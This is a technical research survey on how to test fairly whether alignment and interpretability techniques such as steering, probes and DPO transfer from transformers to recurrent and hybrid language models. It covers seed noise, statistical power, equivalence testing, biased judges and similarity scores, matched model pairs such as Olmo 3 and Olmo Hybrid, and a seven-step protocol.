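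A transfer test ideally needs a noise floor for each architecture. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, released models that allow this. They trained six seeds each of Pythia, Mamba and RWKV, and models with the same seed saw the same text in the same order. From step 80 of 4,000 onward, the log-probabilities that any two models gave to words correlated at 0.93 or higher, even across architectures. This is not strong evidence that architecture hardly matters, because simple properties such as word frequency and common word sequences explain most of the variation in those probabilities. Two models could agree on nearly all of that variation and still respond differently to a steering vector.

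### Wang and colleagues' reference points

Wang and colleagues show how a noise floor makes a result interpretable. They compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, both trained on the Pile. After every layer of each model, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream, and they recorded when the features activated on a million tokens of text. For each Pythia feature, they searched every layer of Mamba for the feature whose activations correlated most closely with those of the Pythia feature.

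On OpenWebText, a collection of web text, the best matches had an average correlation of 0.74. By itself, that number could mean either that Mamba lacks a quarter of what Pythia represents or that the method never scores much higher. So Wang and colleagues repeated the search twice without changing the architecture. They matched the features to those of a second Pythia trained from another seed, and then to those of new autoencoders trained on the original Pythia.

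| Setting | Pythia and Mamba | Two Pythia seeds | Two sets of autoencoders on one Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| SlimPajama | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Code from GitHub | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| SlimPajama, another type of autoencoder | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| SlimPajama, 2.8B models | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

(The October 2024 preprint used OpenWebText for its main result, and the version published at ICLR in 2025 used SlimPajama.)

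Most of the apparent difference between Pythia and Mamba is noise from the autoencoders and from training. Of the 0.26 between 0.74 and a perfect 1, training new autoencoders on the same model accounts for 0.19, retraining Pythia for another 0.05, and switching to Mamba for only the last 0.02. On SlimPajama, switching to Mamba accounts for 0.044. Matching Pythia's features to random ones of equal sparsity gave averages below about 0.2, which serves as a reference point for the low end of the scale.

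The published version also compares the two searches feature by feature. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba was within 0.05 of the best match in the second Pythia. Other features had much worse matches in Mamba, with gaps of up to about 0.23, excluding the most extreme features.

These reference points still leave several things uncontrolled. The study has one alternative Pythia and no alternative Mamba. The alternative is Pythia-2.8B-v0, an earlier release, so it may differ from the main Pythia in more than its seed. The study's hundreds of thousands of features make each average precise, but they come from only three language models, so nobody knows whether a gap of 0.02 or 0.044 would persist with new seeds. Mamba also differs from Pythia in depth, embeddings and training procedure.

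The search favoured Mamba because its 24 layers offered twice as many candidate features as Pythia's 12. If the noise is roughly normal, doubling the candidates raises the expected best-match score by only about 3%, but the extra layers may also contain more near-copies of real matches. This advantage could have hidden part of a true difference.

Simple features, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark, had the highest correlations, and complex ones matched less well. The average correlation could therefore be high even if the rarer features that matter in alignment, such as one for deception, match poorly. Wang and colleagues note that a low correlation doesn't prove a concept is missing, since two features can respond to the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples. They could not identify any feature specific to one architecture.

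Without a noise floor, Wang and colleagues' results for RWKV are ambiguous. Pythia's features had an average best match of 0.61 in RWKV, and RWKV's had 0.49 in Pythia. These scores could reflect a larger architectural difference from Pythia than Mamba's, or poor autoencoder training on RWKV. Wang and colleagues do not claim that Mamba is more like a transformer than RWKV is.

They also traced how Mamba continues a repeated pattern, predicting B after "A B … A". Mamba used much the same procedure as transformers, and changing the recurrent state in layer 17 had by far the largest effect. Information about B entered that state one token late, much as the names did in Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's study. Training Mamba again with a different seed would help here too, because layer 17's large effect could be an accident of one training run.

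*Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* is smaller in scale but better designed. It trained two-layer transformers and two older kinds of recurrent network on five artificial tasks, using eight seeds of each, and compared seeds within every architecture. On a task with nested brackets, a similarity index was 0.90 between the two kinds of recurrent network and 0.55 to 0.68 between those networks and the transformers.

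### How many models does a test need?

Suppose a technique's effect varies across retrained models with a standard deviation of 5 points on both architectures. If researchers train one model of each architecture, the gap between the two effects has a standard error of 7.1 points. Two architectures with no true gap would then show a gap of at least 5 points, in either direction, 48% of the time.

A true gap of 5 points would be detected only about 11% of the time. To be significant at the usual 5% level, which allows false positives in 5% of cases where no gap exists, the measured gap would have to exceed 13.9 points, at least 2.7 times the true gap. Whether or not it is significant, the measured gap would have the wrong sign about a quarter of the time.

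Power is the chance that a test detects a gap that really exists. For a true gap Δ, 80% power at the 5% level requires

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

models per architecture. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With σ = 5 and Δ = 5, n is 15.7, so the researchers need about 16 models of each architecture, or 32 in all. (Allowing for the fact that they must estimate σ from the same models raises this to 17.) Halving the gap to 2.5 points quadruples the number to 63.

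For a gap of 20 points, the formula gives a required sample of one model per architecture. Very large gaps can therefore be informative even in small studies, but only if researchers know σ from another source, since they can't estimate it from one model. With six seeds per architecture, as in Michaelov and colleagues' collection, a test could reliably detect gaps of about 9 points.

The same reasoning applies to Paulo and colleagues' probes, where Mamba led BTLM by at most 0.07. If scores varied across retrained models with a standard deviation of 0.03, two models of the same architecture would differ by 0.07 or more about 10% of the time. The true standard deviation is unknown.

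Pairing models of the two architectures by seed could reduce the number needed. If the paired results rise and fall together, comparing within pairs removes the shared variation, and a correlation of 0.5 would halve the number. But the same seed cannot give a transformer and a Mamba equivalent starting weights, so they may share only the data order. Even for two training methods on one image model, Knopov and Shvai found that scores were almost equally correlated between runs with the same seed (0.878) and runs with different seeds (0.876).

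### Showing that a technique transfers equally well

Failing to find a significant gap does not show that the gap is zero. With one or two models per architecture, a test will probably find no significant difference whether or not the technique transfers.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before seeing any results, researchers choose a margin, the largest gap that would make no practical difference. The test assumes that the true gap is at least that large, in one direction or the other, and the researchers must reject both possibilities. In practice, they check that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin. The invented results below use a margin of 5 points.

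| Measured gap | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 to 4 | Equivalent within the margin |
| 1 | −11 to 13 | Undecided |
| 3.5 | 2.5 to 4.5 | A real gap, but too small to matter |
| 9 | 6 to 12 | A gap larger than the margin |

Showing that two architectures are equivalent within a margin takes slightly more models than detecting a gap the size of that margin. By Knopov and Shvai's formula, a σ of 5 points and a margin of 5 points require about 18 models per architecture for 80% power, even if the true gap is zero. If the true gap is 2 points, they require about 35. Narrowing the margin to 2 points requires about 107, even with no true gap. A developer who only wants to know that a safeguard is no more than 5 points worse on a hybrid can test in one direction, which takes about 13 models per architecture.

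Knopov and Shvai compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs each, and could not establish that they were equivalent. The difference in AUROC was 0.006, within their equivalence margin of 0.01, but the 90% interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043. They later calculated that two runs per method gave them only about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence, and that they would have needed 12.

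Their estimate of 12 is rough because it depends on a σ calculated from only four runs. They tested whether a small pilot study would fix this, using 1,000 copies of an image classifier. They estimated σ from five pilot runs per method, then trained the number of models that the formula gave for 80% power. This established equivalence only 60–66% of the time, depending on the margin, because two-thirds of the pilots led to too few runs. Some seeds gave unusually bad models, and ten pilot runs include none of the worst 5% of seeds about 60% of the time. Using a deliberately high estimate of σ raised the success rate to 78–80%.

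Repeating a test on the same model can make equivalence seem much easier to show than it is. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports results consistent with equivalence within 5% from three runs per condition, but acknowledges that the runs are not independent samples. They used settings that should give identical answers, so they differed only through small irregularities in the servers and hardware. Three such runs of a Mamba would provide data on only one model.

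### Errors that more models cannot remove

A measurement fault usually affects every model of an architecture in the same way, so averaging over 16 seeds makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

#### Scores at the floor or ceiling

Weak models can also make equivalence tests misleading. If no model in a study can do the task, the technique has no effect on either architecture and the results hardly vary between seeds, so the narrow interval around zero passes the test. The researchers would conclude that the technique transfers equally well, even though it worked on neither architecture. The same happens when every model already has a near-perfect score.

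This is a realistic danger with small models, the only ones most researchers can afford to train many times. Models of every size did no better than guessing on four of the eight tasks that van der Wal and colleagues used to measure accuracy. Similarity scores have the same problem. In *Cross-Architecture CKA*, transformers and recurrent networks had moderately similar activations even on tasks where they all performed near chance. An equivalence result is therefore useful only if the technique clearly works on the transformer.

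#### Judges that misread broken text

Bosco and Srinivasan's judge counted Falcon-Mamba's broken, repetitive text as compliance with harmful requests. Simpler scoring methods make the same mistake. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot", and compared the results with an independent judge on 160 replies. They agreed 78% of the time overall, but only 60% at a steering strength of 10 and 50% at 20. Strong steering had reduced many replies to repetition, which contains no refusal phrase. (Each strength had about 20 replies, so these percentages are rough.)

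The scorer also missed 34 of the 80 replies that the judge classified as refusals, mostly because they used different wording. This can create a transfer gap between models that phrase refusals differently. If a technique raises the true refusal rate by 40 points in both a transformer and a recurrent model, and the scorer catches 90% of the transformer's refusals but 57.5% of the recurrent model's, the measured gains are 36 and 23 points. Training more models would not remove this 13-point gap.

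A judge can check for broken text before deciding anything else. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) tells its judge to label a reply invalid if it repeats itself at least four times, is largely incoherent, or contains no meaningful answer. The attack success rate then depends on whether researchers count the invalid replies. If 50 of 100 replies are invalid, 5 are harmful and 45 are refusals, the rate is 5% of all replies but 10% of the valid ones. Reporting all three counts shows the damage from steering.

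#### Similarity scores that depend on width and depth

Studies that compare activations instead of behaviour face another bias. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that common similarity scores rise with the models' width and depth, even when the models have nothing in common.

One such score is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the activations of two models on the same inputs and ranges from 0 to 1. Unrelated activations should score 0. But for n inputs and vectors of length d, purely random activations that vary equally in every direction score about

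d / (n + d)

With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.34 for vectors of length 512 and 0.67 for vectors of length 2,048. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the bias is usually smaller, and more inputs reduce it. Still, two wide models can score higher than two narrow ones just because they are wider.

Reporting only the best match between any two layers inflates scores, just as reporting the best steering layer does, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. Two 12-layer transformers give 144 pairs of layers, while a 12-layer transformer and a 24-layer Mamba give 288. The extra pairs could make the Mamba look more like the first transformer than the second transformer does.

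Researchers can estimate how much similarity is due to chance by shuffling the inputs, so that one model's activations on one text are paired with the other's on a different text. Repeating this many times shows how high a score can get without a real relationship, and researchers can then count only what exceeds that level. If they report the best pair of layers, they must also take the best pair after each shuffle. When Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to earlier evidence that language and vision models become more alike as they grow, the trend in global scores such as CKA largely disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained.

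## Which pairs of models come closest to differing only in architecture?

The closest pair of large models is Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B, a transformer and a hybrid that Ai2 trained with nearly the same recipe.

Researchers can get a pair by training both models from scratch, by replacing some layers of a finished transformer and training it further, or by using two releases from the same developer. In *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs*, Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared four hybrids with their nearest transformer counterparts and considered none of the pairs flawless. The table lists those four pairs, along with Pythia and Mamba.

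| Pair | Origin of the second model | In common | Main known differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, Olmo Hybrid 7B | Trained from scratch | Tokenizer, most data, most post-training | Data mix, shape, several settings |
| Granite 4.0 Micro, Granite 4.0 H-Micro | Trained from scratch | Data recipe | Unclear how closely IBM matched the rest |
| Pythia, Mamba | Trained from scratch | The Pile | Developers, depth, embeddings |
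| Ring-mini-2.0, Ring-mini-linear-2.0 | Converted from a transformer | Base model, similar post-training | Extra training during conversion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Later release | Design outside attention | Size, nine months of development, unknown training changes |

### Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid

Olmo 3 7B is a transformer, but only 8 of its 32 layers use full attention. The other 24 use sliding-window attention with a 4,096-token window. Merrill and colleagues replaced those 24 layers with Gated DeltaNet and kept the 8 full-attention layers.

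The pair therefore compares recurrence with sliding-window attention. For texts shorter than 4,096 tokens, which include most prompts in steering and refusal tests, the window covers the whole text, so Olmo 3 works like an ordinary transformer. On longer texts, its 24 windowed layers lose direct access to older tokens, as recurrent layers do, so the comparison is between two ways of saving memory.

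Several other things changed too.

| | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.8 billion | 7.0 billion |
| Heads per layer | 32 | 30 |
| Vector length | 4,096 | 3,840 |
| Pretraining data | Olmo 3 7B mix | Improved mix from Olmo 3 32B |
| Pretraining tokens | 5.93 trillion | 5.50 trillion |
| Learning-rate schedule | Piecewise | Cosine |
| Batch size in mid-training | Original | Doubled |
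| Long-context method | YaRN | DroPE |
| First post-training stage | Original data | Extra tool-use data |

Ai2's model card, *OLMo Hybrid 7B*, gives the vector lengths and token counts. Mid-training is a shorter stage after pretraining, with more mathematics, code and question-answering data. Merrill and colleagues also merged two mid-training runs for the hybrid, as Ai2 had done for Olmo 3 32B.

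The hybrid has 30 heads instead of Olmo 3's 32, a change made to match the models' size and training speed. With 32 heads, it would have had 7.7 billion parameters and trained slightly more slowly than Olmo 3, whereas with 30 it trained slightly faster.

The data mix is probably the most important remaining difference in pretraining. Bandarkar and colleagues say the two models used exactly the same data recipe, but Merrill and colleagues say they switched to the improved mix for the hybrid. They had first tried the hybrid with the older mix and seen similar trends, though only near the beginning of training.

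A rough calculation suggests that the new data mix did not create most of the hybrid's advantage. Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, so Olmo 3 needed about 1.5 times as many. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses smaller models trained under matched conditions to predict this ratio, giving about 1.3 at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 at 70 billion. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives about 1.6 at 7 billion, close to the observed ratio. The predictions are uncertain, so the data could still account for part of the advantage.

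The long-context method had a larger effect on one result. Olmo 3 marks the order of tokens by rotating its queries and keys. To handle longer texts, YaRN adjusts these rotations, while DroPE removes them. On RULER at 64,000 tokens, the released hybrid scored 85.0 with DroPE and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 with YaRN, a difference of 14.1 points. When Merrill and colleagues used YaRN on the hybrid, it scored 76.9. The architectures therefore differed by 6.0 points when both used YaRN, and switching the hybrid to DroPE added the other 8.1. DroPE may suit hybrids especially well, because recurrent layers already carry information about order. Testing that would require trying DroPE on Olmo 3 too.

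### The same post-training, with mixed results

Merrill and colleagues reused most of Olmo 3's post-training recipe. They fine-tuned the hybrid on long reasoning traces, then on answers without them, and finally applied DPO. They added tool-use examples to the first stage, which made it about 5% longer, and used the same data as Olmo 3 for the other two.

The hybrid's base model was stronger, scoring 41.7 on MMLU Pro against Olmo 3's 37.2. But after DPO the hybrid scored 10.1 on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, while Olmo 3 scored 23.5. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to general requests, the hybrid led 56.3 to 43.3.

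Merrill and colleagues also tested both models just before DPO, so their figures give a transfer gap for it.

| Test | Olmo 3, before and after DPO | Olmo Hybrid, before and after DPO | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 → 23.5 | 6.7 → 10.1 | 13.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 → 20.4 | 8.8 → 10.2 | 11.8 |
| MATH | 65.1 → 79.6 | 66.7 → 72.9 | 8.3 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 51.0 → 69.3 | 47.3 → 57.3 | 8.3 |
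| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1 → 69.1 | 71.9 → 73.6 | 0.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 21.8 → 43.3 | 25.6 → 56.3 | −9.2 |

DPO would appear to transfer badly to hybrids if a researcher tested only mathematics, but to work better on them if the researcher used only AlpacaEval. DPO is usually meant to improve how much people like a model's answers, and AlpacaEval comes closer to measuring that.

The AIME 2024 gap is about four problems, but the same model also scores higher on AIME 2025, MATH and BBH, so the choice of problems probably doesn't explain the gap. An unusually good or bad training run still could, because the comparison has only one model of each architecture.

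#### Was the training data unsuitable?

Much of the early post-training data consists of answers from stronger models, called teachers. In the Interconnects post, Lambert's best guess is that Olmo Hybrid differs enough from earlier Olmo models to need different teachers. Merrill and colleagues cite research showing that the strongest model is not always the best teacher.

This could explain why a better base model gained less in mathematics, but it does not predict which scores should be lower. The same DPO data helped the hybrid less in mathematics but more on AlpacaEval. Training both models on data from several teachers would be a better test. If the hybrid gained less in mathematics with every teacher, the choice of teacher would probably not be the cause.

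Architecture can also be part of the reason the data is unsuitable. Lambert suggests that the architecture may change how the model learns, and therefore which data suits it. New data could then fix a problem that the architecture had helped cause.

#### Was it the decoding code?

Olmo Hybrid needed special serving settings. Rounding errors that build up over a long answer might lower mathematics scores but barely affect short chat answers.

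After the first post-training stage, the hybrid wrote long reasoning traces and scored 66.2 on AIME 2024, only 3.4 points behind Olmo 3. Decoding errors that grow with length should have hurt that version more than the later one, which answers without long reasoning. Such errors therefore probably do not explain most of the 13.4-point gap, unless the two evaluations used different software settings.

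#### Was it the architecture, or the DPO settings?

The score of 66.2 is also evidence against the simplest architectural explanation, that a hybrid cannot carry out long mathematical reasoning. The large gap appeared only during DPO, so that stage's data and settings are the first things to check. Merrill and colleagues report training the hybrid with a normalised version of DPO, using a learning rate of 0.000001 and a β of 5. Without a search over other values, nobody knows whether different settings would have suited the hybrid better.

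Merrill and colleagues also mention the different long-context recipe as a possible cause. They could test this by giving the same post-training to their existing YaRN-extended version of the hybrid.

### Safety and interpretability work on the pair

Merrill and colleagues did not study safety, and they list this as a limitation. Later safety work has focused on the transformer in the pair. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve versions of Olmo 3 7B from different training stages. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers on two sets of harmful prompts.

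| Olmo 3 7B version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Ai2 finished Olmo 3 Instruct with reinforcement learning, but the released Olmo Hybrid Instruct stops at DPO. Comparing the latest version of each would therefore mix a difference in training with the difference in architecture. The training difference could matter, since Olmo 3 Instruct's unsafe rate on AILuminate doubled between supervised fine-tuning and the final version. Comparing the two DPO versions would avoid this mismatch.

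*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studies probe directions and steering in Olmo 3 at several training stages. Repeating those experiments on the corresponding versions of Olmo Hybrid would test two alignment techniques on a fairly closely matched pair of models.

In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) gave both models the same passages and recorded the probability each assigned to the actual next token. The hybrid's probabilities were about 4% higher on content words such as nouns and verbs, and about 2% higher on function words such as "the" and "of". Its advantage almost disappeared on long phrases that repeated earlier text.

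In controlled tests, the hybrid was better at recalling which person or object had a given property, and Olmo 3 was better at predicting closing brackets. The different data mixes could explain part of the hybrid's overall lead. They are less likely to explain why its advantage was larger on opening brackets than on closing ones, because that pattern appeared in prose, Python, HTML and LaTeX.

These results also limit what researchers can achieve by matching models on average loss. Two models with the same loss could still differ in how well they track people and objects, so a probe for that information might do better on the hybrid because the hybrid tracks them better. Similarly, a steering test that depends on repeating part of the prompt could favour the transformer because it is better at repeating text.

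Bandarkar and colleagues compared the models' activations on English sentences and their translations into 13 languages, and found a difference that matters for choosing layers. In ordinary transformers, the similarity between languages rose smoothly towards the middle layers and then fell. In all four hybrids, it changed abruptly around the full-attention layers, usually rising before them, with the sharpest change at the first one. Olmo 3 also has only a few full-attention layers, but showed no such abrupt changes.

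Olmo Hybrid's first full-attention layer is its fourth layer. A researcher who steered both models there would be comparing a smooth part of Olmo 3 with the most abrupt change in the hybrid. (Ai2 explicitly excluded multilingual data from both models' training, so Bandarkar and colleagues consider this pair the least useful of the four for studying languages.)

### Other pairs trained from scratch

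The released 7B pair has no purely recurrent counterpart. NVIDIA's 2024 comparison, by Waleffe and colleagues, covered a transformer, a purely recurrent model (Mamba-2) and a hybrid, each with 8 billion parameters. According to *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026), the hybrid had only a small share of attention layers and outperformed both pure models.

A set of three allows a more informative transfer test than a pair. If a technique worked on the transformer and the hybrid but failed on the pure recurrent model, the lack of attention would be a likely reason. If it worked on all three, attention would not be necessary for the technique to work. However, NVIDIA's study was about language-model performance, and its recurrent layers were Mamba-2. The size comparison by Merrill and colleagues suggests that results for Mamba-2 may not hold for Gated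 DeltaNet.

Merrill and colleagues have also released three smaller models, which Li and Merrill used. The models are a transformer, a hybrid and a pure Gated DeltaNet model, each with about 1 billion parameters. They were trained on a matched data mix and budget, so they avoid the change in data mix that affects the 7B pair. However, a 1B model may be too small to have the behaviour that an alignment technique is meant to change.

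The Mamba models trained on the Pile only go up to 2.8 billion parameters, so researchers can't match them with the larger Pythia models. Both families are base models, so researchers can give them the same post-training instead of relying on two developers' recipes. But the families still differ in depth and in whether their embeddings are tied, and Paulo and colleagues' lens results show that such details can affect an interpretability technique. Michaelov and colleagues' models are better matched in data order, but they were trained for only 4,000 steps.

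### Transformers converted by distillation

Training two large models from scratch is expensive. A cheaper option is to copy a finished transformer, replace some or all of its attention layers with recurrent ones, and train the copy to imitate the original. This is a form of distillation. At each position, training typically reduces

Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where the sum runs over every possible next token v, p is the original model's probability for that token, and q is the copy's. The result is zero when the two models make identical predictions.

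Ring-mini-linear-2.0 and the transformer Ring-mini-2.0 are one such pair. Both came from the same base model. The developers converted Ring-mini-linear-2.0 to a hybrid through distillation, then gave the two models comparable post-training. Four of every five layers in the hybrid are recurrent.

Converting a transformer to another architecture controls for much more of the model's history than training a new model from scratch does. The converted model starts with what the original learned from its pretraining data, and usually keeps its embeddings and feed-forward layers. But this shared history can make an alignment technique look more general than it is.

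Suppose the original transformer represents refusal as a direction r in its residual stream, and its feed-forward layers have learned to respond to r. The converted model starts with those same feed-forward layers. Training has to fit the new recurrent layers to them, which favors preserving r. Steering along r might then succeed in the converted model even if a recurrent model trained from scratch would never have developed such a direction.

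A failure is ambiguous too, because the conversion may have damaged the behaviour. One control would give another copy of the transformer newly initialised attention layers and distil it in the same way. If steering weakened equally in both copies, the retraining would be the likely cause. If it weakened only in the recurrent copy, the new layer type would be a better explanation.

Bandarkar and colleagues' results show that a converted model can still differ internally from the original transformer. For 11 of 13 languages, Ring-mini-linear's activations were less similar across languages than those of its transformer counterpart. Ring-mini-linear also had the abrupt change at the first full-attention layer.

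At that layer, what the attention block added to the residual stream was unusually similar across languages in Olmo Hybrid, Qwen3.5 and the Granite hybrid, and unusually dissimilar in Ring. Conversion might explain the difference, but Ring also uses different types of recurrent and attention layers from the other three. Ling-2.6-flash, which has the same layer types as Ring, also showed unusual dissimilarity.

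The choice of layers to replace also matters. Bandarkar and colleagues distilled a full-attention transformer into hybrids with different layer orders, using multilingual data. The usual repeating pattern, which starts with recurrent layers, did worse than every alternative they tried. The alternatives all started with a full-attention layer, and some learned up to 2.5 times as fast. A technique that fails on one converted model might therefore work on another with the same layers in a different order.

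### Why a hybrid is a poor stand-in for a pure recurrent model

A hybrid model still has attention, so a technique that works on a hybrid may depend on attention. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 on a prompt, kept either attention's stored keys and values or the recurrent state, and had each model answer from that memory alone.

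With only the keys and values, the models retained 64–98% of their accuracy at retrieving exact information from the prompt, but accuracy fell to zero with only the recurrent state. But the recurrent state alone preserved the language of the answer 70–80% of the time, compared with 1% for the keys and values alone. The persona set up in the prompt also survived through the recurrent state.

Afendulev and colleagues then combined the keys and values from one prompt with the recurrent state from another. The content of the models' answers came from the first prompt and the language from the second.

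These experiments suggest which alignment techniques might depend on attention, though they did not test any. A safety rule written in the prompt could work in a hybrid because attention can look up its exact wording, but a pure recurrent model might lose it. Steering a model's tone or persona may be more likely to transfer, since the recurrent state seems to carry much of that information.

*Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) found a similar division when it disabled parts of a hybrid model. Disabling attention raised loss more than disabling the recurrent layers on questions that required retrieval (5.3 against 1.5), while disabling the recurrent layers raised it more on ordinary text (3.7 against 1.3).

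Li and Merrill's three 1B models are a transformer, a pure recurrent model that never had attention, and a hybrid. Late in training, the recurrent model's average loss was about the same as the transformer's. But on tokens that completed a repeated five-token phrase, its loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher than that of the other two models, so it gave the correct token a probability about 10–18% lower. The hybrid had no comparable weakness, even though only a quarter of its layers used attention.

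Suppose a technique improves a safety score by 20 points on a transformer and 19 on a hybrid. This result doesn't show how well the technique would work on a pure recurrent model. The gain there could be close to zero if the technique works through exact recall, or just as large if it works through the recurrent state.

Testing a hybrid's components separately provides more information. Bosco and Srinivasan's edit to Zamba2's Mamba output shows that a technique can act on the recurrent layers. But Zamba2's attention layers were running during that experiment and could have supplied information that a purely recurrent model would lack.

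## What would a fair transfer test require?

The answer depends on what the researchers want to know. A transfer test can ask one of three questions:

- The as-is question: does the technique work on the available models as they are?
- The architecture question: does a change of architecture alone change the technique's effect?
- The effort question: can someone make the technique work on the new architecture at a reasonable cost?

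A company that plans to use Kimi K3 needs to answer the as-is question. If a steering vector fails to make K3 refuse harmful requests, the safeguard has failed, whether the cause is the recurrent layers, Moonshot's post-training or a bug in the serving software. Matching K3 with a similar transformer would remove the conditions the company faces. But an as-is result may change with the next software update, and it is weak evidence about other models.

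Whether the architecture causes a failure matters for predicting how future models will behave. If refusal steering fails on a hybrid because the model had little safety training, better training may fix it, but a failure caused by the recurrent layers will probably recur in other models with similar layers.

The effort question suits a developer who is deciding whether to abandon a safeguard that a week of tuning might fix. The developer should decide beforehand how much effort is reasonable, because people could make almost any technique work with unlimited effort.

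Medical researchers make a similar choice. In 1967, the statisticians Schwartz and Lellouch distinguished explanatory trials, which test a treatment under controlled conditions, from pragmatic trials, which test it in routine practice. *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* notes that real trials fall between the two. According to *Making trials matter*, clinicians' most frequent complaint about trials is that researchers give too little attention to whether the results apply in practice. A tightly matched test of two language models is open to the same complaint.

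### Is it artificial to isolate architecture?

Developers choose an architecture together with its data and settings, so changing only the architecture can produce a model that nobody would choose to build.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) shows how much redesign a strict comparison can require. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, including transformers and three families of recurrent model: Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and the simpler gated linear attention. If the residual stream's vectors have length d, each recurrent block's memory holds 256d numbers by default in gated linear attention, 384d in Gated DeltaNet and 512d in Mamba-2. Allen-Zhu set all three to 256d. For Mamba-2, this meant replacing every second recurrent layer with a feed-forward layer, and Allen-Zhu states that the conclusions about Mamba-2 apply only to this altered version.

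A Mamba-2 developer could fairly object that the comparison halved the model's memory. But if Allen-Zhu had kept the original sizes, readers could have mistaken the effect of memory size for the effect of how the models update their memories.

In the same study, Gated DeltaNet beat gated linear attention at every size, but its lead nearly vanished when Allen-Zhu added Canon layers to both. Canon layers are short convolutions that mix each token with the three before it, so much of the apparent benefit of Gated DeltaNet's more elaborate update rule may have come from mixing neighbouring tokens. An alignment researcher could also wrongly attribute a gap to the recurrent state when a small convolution causes it.

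So the objection limits the conclusions of a matched test to the two designs compared, but the test is still useful. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that researchers have no clear idea of what a representative sample of language models would be. A claim about "7B hybrids with three Gated DeltaNet layers per attention layer" is easier to defend than one about "recurrent models". Researchers can also run the test twice, once with a shared training recipe and once with the recipe that each design's developers recommend. If the gap appears both times, the recipe is less likely to be the cause.

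### Seven steps

The full protocol is for the architecture question.

| Step | Confound it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a matched pair | Size, training data | None if a pair exists, otherwise pretraining |
| 2. Match the strength of the behaviour | Post-training, floor and ceiling effects | Extra post-training, and possibly hiding a real difference in learning |
| 3. Run positive controls | Software faults, insensitive tests | Engineering time |
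| 4. Fix the allowed adaptations | Wrong place of application, shifting definitions | Less freedom to pursue surprises |
| 5. Give equal tuning budgets | Settings chosen for transformers | A full search on both models |
| 6. Repeat over seeds | Chance | Training costs multiplied by the number of seeds |
| 7. Report the gap with its uncertainty | Chance mistaken for a finding | More inconclusive results |

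An as-is test doesn't require matching or tuning, but it still needs positive controls. An effort test needs a recorded budget for the new model, but not a matched pair.

Researchers should be particularly careful about data when choosing a pair. In Nvidia's tests of 8B transformers trained on a trillion tokens each, average benchmark scores ranged from 53.2 to 60.1 depending on the dataset. On the same benchmarks, adding Canon layers to Allen-Zhu's 8B transformer raised the score by only about 1 point. A difference in data could easily hide an architectural effect of that size, or create a false one. The 7B pair from Merrill and colleagues is still the obvious starting point for most groups, despite its change of data mix.

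For the second step, Szablewski and colleagues offer a usable standard. Apart from one group of OLMo models, all their models showed a quirk at rates within 6 percentage points of a reference model's. They recommend that, at a minimum, researchers match these rates and report them.

Positive controls should test the measurement as well as the software. In medicine, assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to detect that a treatment is worse when it is. *Dose reduction and withdrawal strategy for TNF-inhibitors*, a trial design, explains that a third group given a clearly inferior treatment can demonstrate this ability. The equivalent here is to test a deliberately weakened version of the technique on the transformer. If the test cannot distinguish the weakened version from the full one, it could also miss a gap of that size between architectures.

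Allen-Zhu gives an example of an insensitive test. In a common test of recall, a model must find one odd sentence containing a "magic number" in a long text. With 500 tokens, every transformer and recurrent model scored at least 99.4%. Allen-Zhu then hid five ordinary statements of people's birth years in 500 tokens of Wikipedia text and asked for one of the years. The transformers still scored at least 99.5%, but the recurrent models fell as low as 72.5%. A harder question that required linking two statements was also uninformative, because nearly every model scored close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

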